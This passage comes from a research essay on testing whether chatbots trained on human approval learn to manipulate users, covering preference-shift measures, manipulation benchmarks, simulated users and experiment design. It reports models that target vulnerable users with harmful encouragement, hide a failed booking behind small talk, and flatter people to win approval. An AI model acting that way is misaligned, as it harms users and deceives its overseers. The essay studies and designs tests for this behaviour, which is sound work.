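The average purchase rates are still 34% and 41%, but they don't show most of what changed. The approval-trained model's effect on customers varies with what the note says they want by 18 points more than the other version's does. Measuring this doesn't require deciding how many customers should buy a warranty. Some of this may be good service, since an adviser should consider a customer's wishes. Real customers would also sometimes contradict the note, which would shrink the note's effect for both versions.

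An earlier checkpoint isn't a neutral baseline either. If it already flattered people and approval training left the flattery unchanged, the comparison would show no effect even though both versions were steering customers. The comparison can show the effect of approval training, but researchers need a separate standard to judge whether the model's total influence is acceptable.

### Natural and induced changes in preferences

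People's preferences change over weeks or months whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose average interest in true crime, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 55 among people without a certain video app and from 50 to 70 among those who use it. If researchers compare users only with their own earlier answers, they will attribute a 20-point change to the app. If they randomly assign people to use the app or go without it, they can estimate that 5 of those points are a natural shift and that the app induced the other 15.

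In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to the software that chooses what appears in a person's feed. They were concerned that a system trained for long-term engagement would shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Engagement figures can't reveal such a shift, because people will click on things that suit their new tastes.

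Ideally, the natural shift would be how a person's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues approximated it with a system that recommends items at random. They then scored how well the items people chose under the real recommender matched three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | System trained for long-term engagement | System trained on all three scores |
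|---|---|---|
| The person's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first system gave people items that they had come to like but would not have liked otherwise. Training on all three scores largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the first system.

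These results came from simulated users in an environment designed to reward changing their preferences. They show that the comparison can detect an induced shift, but not that real recommenders cause one. With real people, researchers would have to infer preferences from choices by assuming how the two are related.

Both comparison standards also have weaknesses. If initial preferences are the standard, a system that stopped anyone from developing new interests would score well. Random recommendations allow for change, but they influence people too, and a chatbot has no equivalent because random replies would be nonsense. Natural shifts aren't always good, since someone might start gambling without a chatbot and avoid it with one.

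### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed training a system so that it gains nothing from changing people's preferences. Its example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the long way round and 10 for taking the short way, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way.

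The new objective calculates the reward of each plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them no longer increases the reward, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for another reason, the agent will still use the short way. In symbols, an ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises U(*a*, Z(*a*)), where U is the reward and Z(*a*) is the person's position after that action. The new agent maximises U(*a*, Z(*d*)), where *d* is a default action such as leaving the person alone.

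*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the underlying test of an agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if choosing its effect on that thing, separately from its effects on everything else, would change its reward. The ordinary agent has an incentive to control the person's position, and the new objective removes it.

For a recommender, Z would be the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how these would develop by default: simulate a system that the designers trust, use a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume that they stay the same. In their simulation, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations, which aren't chosen to change preferences, caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

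The same calculation would be useful as a measurement because it would separate sales that a chatbot made by finding what customers already wanted from sales it made by changing what they wanted. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments generally can't separate the two once an interaction lasts more than one step. Suppose a chatbot persuades a customer to start a free trial, which makes a later purchase easier and also changes what she wants. To isolate the first effect, researchers would need to see what she would do with the trial in place but with the preferences she would have had without it. They can calculate this in a simulation, but with real people they have to rely on further assumptions.

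Applying the idea to a chatbot raises another problem, because honest explanations also win approval by changing what people believe. If the objective excluded every gain that came through a user's beliefs, the chatbot would not be rewarded for teaching someone well.

### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparing an AI system with inaction. Write π for the system's way of acting, π₀ for always doing nothing, and θ for the sequence of a person's preferences over time. The system influences the person if

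P(θ | π) ≠ P(θ | π₀),

which means that the preferences are likely to develop differently with the system than without it. This definition covers good influence as well as bad, so the researchers also compare eight rules for deciding what a system should aim for.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He strongly objects the first time, which counts as −100, but the material turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him produces a positive total by the third exposure. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet, which would change what he wants and leave him unhappy.

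| Preferences by which the system judges its actions | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to convert Bob |
| Final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial preferences | People can't outgrow bad preferences, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on their natural development, and can still reward influence |
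| Those at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Those at the moment of each action, ignoring the future | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose the wrong set, and the system can still push people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

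Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the rule that uses final preferences, because raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. A dark pattern experiment that relied on satisfaction surveys at the end would have the same weakness.

It is also unclear what inaction means for a chatbot. Silence is not a neutral response to someone who has asked for help, and without a chatbot, that person might ask a friend, search the web or give up. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

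A test of approval training can use the earlier checkpoint as the baseline instead of inaction. Researchers could randomly assign some people to use it for two months and others to use the approval-trained version, then compare how the two groups' preferences changed. The difference would be an effect of the training, and researchers wouldn't have to specify how preferences develop naturally. They would still have to decide whether the change was bad. They could start with changes that people would reject under both their initial and final preferences, but that would miss anyone who, like Bob, came to approve of what had happened to them.

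## Which parts of the method fail in conversation?

Dark pattern experiments are easy to interpret because everyone in a group sees the same screen, the researchers know which button it favours, and the outcome is an immediate yes-or-no choice. Conversations with a chatbot have none of these features. Researchers can still randomly assign people to different models and find out whether one changes people's choices more than another. But it is much harder to decide what to measure and when, and to work out what caused any difference.

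### Replies change with every run

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI agents cope with dark patterns on 55 real websites. They inserted their own patterns instead of using those already there, so that the designs would be consistent and repeatable. They also kept the wording and layout nearly constant, because small changes could affect behaviour.

Researchers can't hold a chatbot's replies constant in this way. Most chatbots pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a frank answer on one run and a flattering one on the next. Researchers can instead test the model as a whole and average over its replies. This gives a valid choice shift for the model, but it doesn't show which replies produced the shift. Repeating the experiment also requires the same checkpoint, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn.

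Scripting some of the conversation is a partial fix. In the test chats for *AI Watchdog* (2026), the chatbot is told to use a particular dark pattern at a set turn. While helping to plan a trip, it compliments the user at turn 3. At turn 6 it warmly describes one option as "a boutique gem" and gives the alternative a single plain sentence. Coders then checked 150 turns to see whether the scripted patterns were recognisable. Scripts like these can show how a tactic affects people, but not whether a trained model would use it.

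Researchers can also script the user's messages. In a sales test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), the buyer asks every model the same five factual questions, and software checks the answers against a record of the product's defects. This makes models easy to compare, but a real customer would ask follow-up questions.

### Replies depend on the person

Averaging over many conversations removes random variation, but it can also hide how a chatbot adapts to particular users. Williams and colleagues' models learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Suppose a model similarly targets 2% of real customers and raises their purchase rate from 30% to 80%, without affecting anyone else. The overall purchase rate rises only from 30% to 31%. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 33,000 people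 in each group, but fewer than 20 if they could recruit only the targeted customers.

Researchers can fix this by asking people beforehand about traits a model might exploit, such as loneliness or trust in chatbots, and analysing the results separately for people with those traits. This works only if the researchers guess which traits matter. A model may respond to something they never asked about, such as how a person phrases a question.

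### There may be no option to count

A model trained on approval has no product to sell, so researchers have to define its direction of influence separately for each person. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, did something similar with a persuasive chatbot. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and the chatbot then argued for the other side. The researchers scored each person as

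(belief afterwards − belief before) × s,

where s is 1 if the chatbot argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against. A positive score always means that the chatbot moved the person its way.

To test for sycophancy, researchers could let s stand for the direction the person already leaned. Someone who moves from 70 to 80 and someone who moves from 30 to 20 would then both score +10, although their average agreement would stay at 50.

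This would catch a model that reinforces people's opinions, but not one that wins approval in other ways. The chatbot that asked about the weather in New York was hiding a failed booking, which users' opinions about New York would not have revealed. Researchers could read some of the transcripts to see what a model does, then test for it in conversations with new participants. They would still miss any manipulation that looks harmless in a transcript.

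### One conversation can change many things

A conversation may change a person's beliefs, mood, plans and trust in the chatbot. Recording all of these makes researchers less likely to miss an effect but more likely to find one by chance. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the model has no effect. Researchers therefore need to name their main outcome in advance.

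Beliefs can also move back and forth during a conversation. Moore and colleagues asked participants to rate the claim after every message from the chatbot. In one group of 44 people, beliefs ended about 4 points from where they started. In another group of 40, they moved about 44 points, mostly early, and then moved part of the way back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well.

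The division into two groups is uncertain, because the statistical method divides people into groups whether or not there is a natural gap between them. But the drift back suggests that the measured effect depends on when researchers ask. Asking repeatedly creates another problem, because people may stick to a number they have already given.

### Influence can build up over weeks

A dark pattern on a screen has had its effect by the time the person clicks. A chatbot that someone uses every day may have a tiny effect each time and a large one over a year, or its effects may fade between conversations. Researchers therefore can't reliably estimate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions.

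Running the experiment for longer would fix this, and the eight-week study of covert political persuasion shows that it's possible. But people drop out, and which chatbot they use may affect who does. Suppose 100 people start with a flattering chatbot and 100 with a frank one. After two months, 10 have quit the flattering one and 30 have quit the frank one, including 20 who left because it contradicted them. Comparing only the remaining users would make the frank chatbot's group look more open to criticism than it was at the start. Researchers can avoid this by following up with everyone they assigned, including those who quit, though some won't answer.

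### Counting tactics instead

Another approach uses the list of dark patterns without the experiment. Researchers send a model prompts that might draw out manipulative replies and count how often it gives them. The best-known test of this kind, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), has 660 prompts in six categories. The researchers wrote the first examples by hand, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results.

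Each of 14 models gave one reply to each prompt. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged whether each reply, including their own, contained a dark pattern. The last column of the table gives these judges' agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Category | What counts | Share of replies | Judges' agreement with people |
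|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| User retention | Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Appearing to be a person | 35% | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44 to 0.49 |
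| Sycophancy | Being untruthful to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 0.27 to 0.73 |

Averaged across categories, the rate was 48% overall and ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All 14 models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so these rates are no guide to current models.

The rates also don't measure how often the models manipulated people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns. In one user retention prompt, a lonely person asks the chatbot to talk for a while because they "could really use a friend right now". A warm answer could count as a dark pattern, even though the person asked for it. The harmful generation category includes writing a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets, which is dangerous but doesn't steer the user who requested it. The low rate for sycophancy isn't very reassuring,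 because the example prompt asks whether the Earth is flat, and a model can reject that idea while still flattering people about their quarrels.

Sneaking, the most common pattern, is also one of the patterns on which the judges agreed least with people. The choice of judge can greatly change the rates. In one set of scores in the paper's appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of sneaking is 36%, compared with 84% in the main results. The ranking of the models is much more stable, so DarkBench is better for comparing models than for measuring how manipulative any of them is.

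### Newer benchmarks

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in four-turn conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios include a choice between a safe savings account and a riskier investment. GPT-4o plays the user and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest totals, averaging more than 30 out of 150 points. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, despite being about as capable. No model flatly denied a fact or doubled down on a false claim in any of the 13,000 conversations. Flattering feedback was among the most common tactics.

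The simulated user kept its own judgement less well when the manipulation score was higher, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o was both the simulated user and the scorer, so the correlation is weak evidence that these tactics work on people.

A low manipulation score in one setting may not predict a low score in another. Zaman and colleagues ran six models through 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, debating and selling a product. They ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when its instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings between five of the tasks. The average correlation was only 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in debates ranked last in sales.

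With only six models, the correlation between any two tasks is imprecise. The tasks also used different measures, such as false answers in sales and changes in the jurors' beliefs in debates, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, if models had a strong general tendency to manipulate, the average correlation should have been well above zero.

### Does it matter that nobody is influenced?

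These benchmarks measure whether a reply resembles something on a list, but not whether it changes anyone's choice. The DeepMind experiments suggest that this is a serious limitation, since a model told to manipulate used far more manipulative tactics in policy conversations without changing significantly more minds.

Defenders can reply that, under the process criterion, an attempt is objectionable even if it fails. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) scores models on whether they try to persuade someone of something harmful, because an attempt that fails on one person may succeed on someone more vulnerable, or when a model repeats it to many people.

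Benchmarks are also cheap to run, so a developer can test every checkpoint on thousands of prompts before anyone outside the company uses the model, and see whether a tactic becomes more common during approval training. This makes them a good way to find behaviour worth testing on people. A low score is less useful, because a model can also influence people by leaving things out or describing one option more warmly, which a list of tactics may not cover.

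### Which tactics do people notice?

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people 11 short scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

| Tactic | People who noticed it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Promoting particular brands | 31 |
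| Posing as a qualified professional | 29 |
| Padding the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Using sources without disclosing them | 15 |

People noticed replies that broke an obvious rule or got in their way, but tended to miss tactics that looked like normal chatbot behaviour. When a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, one participant found the reply "heart-warming", then felt deceived after considering a more cautious answer. Seeing an alternative may therefore help people recognise influence in replies they would otherwise rate highly.

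The comparison between tactics is rough, because each tactic had only one scenario and some scenarios were much more extreme than others. The intimacy scenario involved a sexually explicit chat with a 14-year-old, so people were unlikely to miss it. All the participants were aged 18 to 29, and many studied computing or design. They also read two replies side by side and answered a direct question about manipulation, so people using a chatbot normally would probably notice less.

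Shi and colleagues report that participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognised the manipulation. Some enjoyed the flattery even though they knew it was exaggerated. A rater in approval training may therefore reward a tactic even after spotting it.

Participants also disagreed about who was to blame. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. With ordinary dark patterns, people overwhelmingly blame the company, since someone must have designed the screen. Complaints may therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation by chatbots, because people who blame themselves or "the AI" have less reason to complain to the developer.

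### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users would solve several of these problems, because researchers can run the same simulated user through thousands of conversations without harming anyone. The best evidence for using them comes from fixed screens, where Guo and colleagues found that 29 people and five AI agents were vulnerable to similar dark patterns. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided confirmshaming and fake social proof more than 85% of the time.

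Human behavior is harder to imitate in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer service tasks, using the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, who were more cooperative and volunteered more information. When GPT-4o played the user, about half of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated users also rated the service more generously than people did, which is a serious flaw if their ratings are meant to stand in for human approval.

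Two studies tested whether models can predict changes of mind. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to imitate 391 British participants who had read comments about topics such as weight loss drugs. When the models were given each participant's starting opinion, only one of the six showed a significant overall bias toward one direction. Without it, all six did. The simulated opinions also changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. A simulation that runs for many rounds is therefore likely to drift from how people would behave, even if it starts from real opinions.

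Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on replies from an online forum where people say whether an argument has changed their mind. Half the replies had changed the mind of the person who started the discussion. Playing that person, the models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about half for guessing. Predicting a stranger's reaction is hard for anyone, so these errors aren't purely a failing of the models. But the models also gave emotional appeals too little weight, which matters in a test of manipulation.

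The choice of simulated user can reverse a result. Moore and colleagues included a crude persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. It ranked first out of six persuaders against one kind of simulated user and second against another, ahead of most of the leading models. They then built a simulated user that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule. The crude persuader came last against this version. A judge model rated the new version about as humanlike as real people, but it was barely better than the others at reproducing individual people's changes of belief.

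Simulated users also imitate some groups of people less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that they were the worst match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. However, *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that an earlier study, SimulatorArena, found that simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. In those tasks the user mostly wants a good answer, so the result may not extend to manipulation, which depends on the user's weaknesses.

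Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This is sensible for approval training too, provided the smaller set includes tasks where the simulation found no problem, since those could reveal what the simulated users missed.

### How much steering can researchers expose people to?

Yue and colleagues used a simulated user partly so that no real person would be manipulated. Studies with people need other safeguards. Guo and colleagues got approval from an ethics board, checked every design for extreme shaming, and explained the study's real purpose at the end. Shi and colleagues warned participants that some replies might be emotionally manipulative and let them skip any scenario. Such warnings are fair to participants, but they prompt people to look for manipulation, which makes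 their reactions a worse guide to what ordinary users would notice.

An ethics board can review the screens in a dark pattern experiment before approving it, but not a chatbot's replies, which are generated during the experiment. Researchers can filter the replies before participants see them, but this removes some of the behaviour they want to measure and may miss subtler manipulation.

Debriefing is also less effective in conversation. Once Luguri and Strahilevitz told people that the protection plan didn't exist, they had nothing to cancel. But someone who learns after two months that their chatbot was flattering them may already have left a job or fallen out with a friend as a result.

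These experiments may underestimate a model's effect on the people most at risk, because those people are the hardest to include. Researchers have good reason to exclude anyone in a mental health crisis, but a model may have its largest effects on those users.

A company that compares two versions it already offers doesn't add much risk, but its users may not know they are in an experiment. If earlier tests suggest that one version is harmful, giving that version to anyone also becomes hard to justify. Researchers can use low-stakes choices instead, such as which novel to take home, but the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to stop taking their medication.

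## What would an adequate test look like?

Published experiments contain most of the parts of an adequate test. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after approval training without telling evaluators which version they were judging. Other researchers have given people choices in which one option was provably better, asked people whether they noticed any steering, and followed chatbot users for weeks. The design proposed below combines these parts, but no research team has run it yet.

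### A choice with a right answer

Researchers randomly assign people to the checkpoint from just before or just after approval training. Both versions have the same interface and instructions, which don't mention steering. Neither the participants nor the people who score the conversations know which version is which. If the budget allows, a third group uses a copy trained on accuracy for the same length of time.

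The participants then need a decision in which one option is better for them whatever their tastes. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gave participants such a decision. They chose how much of 100 units of experimental money to put into an index fund each period, then chose between two providers. The first charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. If the index doesn't move, someone who invests 45 units ends up with (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units from the first provider and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 from the second. For someone who invests 100, the second is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. Both funds follow the same index, so the better provider stays better however the market moves.

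Without advice, 63.7% of people picked the better provider. The share was 87.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote the better provider and 34.4% with one instructed to promote the worse, so the task leaves room for a model to help or mislead. Its weakness is that people had little at stake. Under the payment rules, someone who picked the wrong provider could expect to lose less than 10 pence. A test of approval training should make that mistake cost at least a few pounds, since people may check advice more carefully when they have more to lose.

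Before the conversation, researchers also ask people which provider they lean towards. Suppose that 64 of every 100 people lean towards the better provider and 36 towards the worse one. These results are invented:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Approval-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards the better provider and chose it | 60 of 64 | 63 of 64 |
| Leaned towards the worse provider but chose the better one | 18 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
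| Chose the better provider overall | 78% | 72% |

The overall rate falls by only 6 points, but the approval-trained model corrects half as many mistakes. A model that had learned to agree with people would produce this pattern.

A model that had become worse at arithmetic might also endorse the worse provider. Greubel and colleagues checked their chatbot by asking it to identify the better provider for 1,000 random investment amounts, without telling it to promote either, and it was right 99% of the time. Researchers can run the same check on both checkpoints. If both pass, but the later one endorses the worse provider to people who already favour it, poor arithmetic is not the reason.

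The fund task wouldn't detect a chatbot that hides its own failures, like the booking assistants that Williams and colleagues trained. A second task could turn their simulation into an experiment with people. Participants ask the assistant to book a real cinema ticket for them, and the booking tool fails for a random half of them. Anyone who learns of the failure can book another way before a deadline. Researchers count how many people in each group end up without a ticket.

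### What to record

The approval rating should be the same signal the developer used in training, such as a thumbs-up, and people should give it before they learn how their choice turned out.

Asking two questions about awareness works better than asking one. Salvi and colleagues first asked whether people had noticed any bias, then which books the system had favoured. Few of those who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported bias, but about 80% of the books those few named were sponsored. People mostly failed to suspect anything, rather than suspecting the wrong books. Answers from the group that used the earlier checkpoint provide a baseline for how often people report steering. It also helps to ask how sure people are of their choice. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained on human approval.

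One fund choice is too small to affect anyone's life, so measuring welfare requires longer use. After the first session, participants keep their assigned version for three weeks and use it for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same length with 1,364 Americans. People who used a sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better understood than people who used a neutral one. But they ended slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations).

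General emotional wellbeing did not differ between the groups, so a survey of mood alone would have missed the effect on social satisfaction. The welfare questions should relate closely to what people discuss with the chatbot. The result needs to be replicated because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic through instructions rather than training.

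An adequate test would also follow up weeks later, so that researchers don't count a temporary drop in wellbeing as harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. Discussing a problem lowered wellbeing at first, but two to three weeks later the groups did not differ.

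People's opinions of a chatbot also change as they use it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found that participants felt closer to their chatbot and thought it more useful as the days passed, whether or not it used any personal information about them. Without a group using the earlier checkpoint over the same weeks, researchers could mistake this change for an effect of training.

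A test that gives people three weeks of personal advice from a model that may have learned to mislead needs a safety filter. Luettgau and colleagues used one that blocked harmful replies and generated replacements. Without it, 22 of their participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Researchers should save the blocked replies and compare the number from each checkpoint, since these replies are also evidence.

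### Reading the results

Each row of the table compares the approval-trained model with the earlier checkpoint. "Worse choices" includes sticking with a mistaken leaning that the earlier checkpoint would have corrected.

| Approval | Choices | Welfare | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Better | Up | Better help |
| Up | Worse | Down | Learned steering |
| Up | Worse | No clear change | Steering whose harm is small, slow or missed by the survey |
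| Up | No clear change | No clear change | A more pleasant manner |
| Up | No clear change | Down | Harm outside the test decisions, such as growing reliance on the chatbot |
| Up | Better | Down | Better help with the tasks, but a bad influence elsewhere |
| No clear change | Worse | Down | A harmful side effect of training that these users did not reward |

The rows with mixed results need more evidence. If choices got worse but welfare didn't change, researchers can test what people understood. People who chose the worse fund and misremember its fees were probably misinformed, which is a fault under the process criterion even if nobody is measurably worse off. If people remember the fees correctly, the transcripts may show whether the model reassured them or just failed to object.

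Luettgau and colleagues' results resemble these mixed cases, although they did not compare checkpoints. Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, yet they were no better or worse off than the control group. Even in the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so self-reports tend to overstate influence. The fund and ticket tasks avoid this problem by recording what people do.

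The result is hardest to act on if users make better choices but their welfare falls. A developer can't average the two measures, because saving a few pounds on fees doesn't make up for a worse relationship with a friend. The developer would have to find out which conversations lowered welfare.

If the accuracy-trained group shows the same pattern as the approval-trained one, extra training of any kind may be responsible, and the case for blaming approval is weak.

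### How many people?

For a yes-or-no choice, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect as large as that of Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild screens, which raised acceptance from 11.3% to 25.8%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.292 ÷ 0.0210, or about 110 people.

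| Effect to detect | Rates | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The mild dark patterns | 11.3% and 25.8% | 110 |
| The invented fall in better fund choices | 78% and 72% | 810 |
| The same fall, only among people who leaned the wrong way | 50% and 25% | 55 |
| A 50-point rise among 2% of users, tested on everyone | 11.3% and 12.3% | 16,300 |
| The same rise, tested only on those users | 11.3% and 61.3% | About a dozen |

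If researchers ask people about their leanings beforehand, they would need to recruit about 150 people for each group in the fund experiment instead of 810. About 150 recruits would be enough to find 55 who lean the wrong way.

The last two rows describe a model that targets a small minority, as Williams and colleagues' model did. The average rises by only 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, and detecting that rise takes 32,600 people in all.

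If researchers can identify the targeted users, the formula gives 11 people per group. The formula is only a rough guide for groups this small, and a standard correction raises the figure to about 15. Researchers would have to screen about 50 people to find each targeted user, so two groups of 12 would require screening 1,200 people.

No real questionnaire would pick them out perfectly. Suppose it flags 10% of users, including everyone the model targets. Then only a fifth of the flagged people are targets, so the average effect among them is 10 points, and each group needs about 210 people. To find enough people for both groups, the researchers would have to screen about 4,200, which is about an eighth of 32,600. If the questionnaire still flagged 10% of users but missed half of the targets, each group would need about 740 people and the researchers would have to screen almost 15,000.

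### What if nobody knows who is vulnerable?

Traits that seem sensible to screen for may not predict who is more vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to test whether sycophancy had larger effects on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no evidence that it did. These people could still be more vulnerable, because the study had only about 340 people in each group, barely enough to detect the average effects. Showing that an effect differs between two halves of a sample takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

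Researchers can make better guesses about which traits to screen for by testing the model with matched user profiles. They write pairs of messages from imaginary users that are identical except for one trait, such as living alone, and send each pair to both checkpoints many times. If the approval-trained model treats the two users more differently than the earlier checkpoint does, that trait is worth screening for. This is inexpensive and exposes nobody to harm. However, it finds only differences in what the model writes, so it misses cases where the same reply would sway one person but not another.

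Researchers can look for differences in how people react by splitting their participants into two halves. They use the first half to build a rule that predicts, from the opening survey, whom the model will affect most. They then rank the second half by that rule and check whether the people at the top were affected more. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) provides a statistical test for such rankings. In its simulations, larger samples steadily improved the test's chance of detecting a difference when the rule predicted the effect itself, but not when it predicted only who would fare badly anyway.

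Greubel and colleagues' results illustrate why that distinction matters. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Among those who invested less, the rate fell from 28.1% to 15.8%. The rate fell by about 39 percentage points among the people who were better at the task and by only 12 among the others, partly because the others' rate was already low. Researchers who had screened for poor financial judgement would have picked the group in which the chatbot changed fewer choices.

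Searching through dozens of subgroups is a poor alternative. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of medical risk models, covered 78 patient subgroups with a median of 308 patients, when roughly 8,000 were needed to detect a 5-point gap reliably. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) recommends adjusting for people's other characteristics to recover some of the lost precision. This helps, but researchers should still choose a few subgroups in advance and treat any other findings as hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

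### Dropouts and the written plan

The longer a study lasts, the more people leave it. The five-day trial lost about 10% of the people who finished the first session, and 16% of those using a chatbot in the three-week trial did not complete it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, reached only 37% of its original participants after about a year. To finish with 1,000 people, researchers would have to start with roughly 1,110 at the five-day trial's dropout rate, 1,190 at the three-week trial's, and 2,700 at the survey's. Luettgau and colleagues kept losses to about 5% by asking for only one follow-up session, after two to three weeks.

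Equal dropout rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, 900 of whom answer the final survey. Of those who answer, 70% are satisfied in the approval-trained group and 66% in the other. If everyone who left the first group was dissatisfied and everyone who left the second was satisfied, the true figures would be 63% and 69.4%, and the ranking would reverse. That extreme is unlikely, but reporting it shows how much the missing people could change the result. The fund and ticket choices should come in the first session, when almost everyone is still taking part.

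Preregistration means publishing the main outcomes, sample size, subgroups and exclusions before collecting data. It stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. Salvi and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that "Sponsored" labels would reduce the chatbot's influence and that people would stick with their books after learning the truth, so readers can see that the results supported neither prediction.

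Greubel and colleagues excluded people who got any comprehension question wrong twice. They did this before the conversation, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it may remove the people a chatbot could mislead most easily. The plan for a manipulation test could keep people who fail the questions and report results with and without them.

### When is an effect small enough to ignore?

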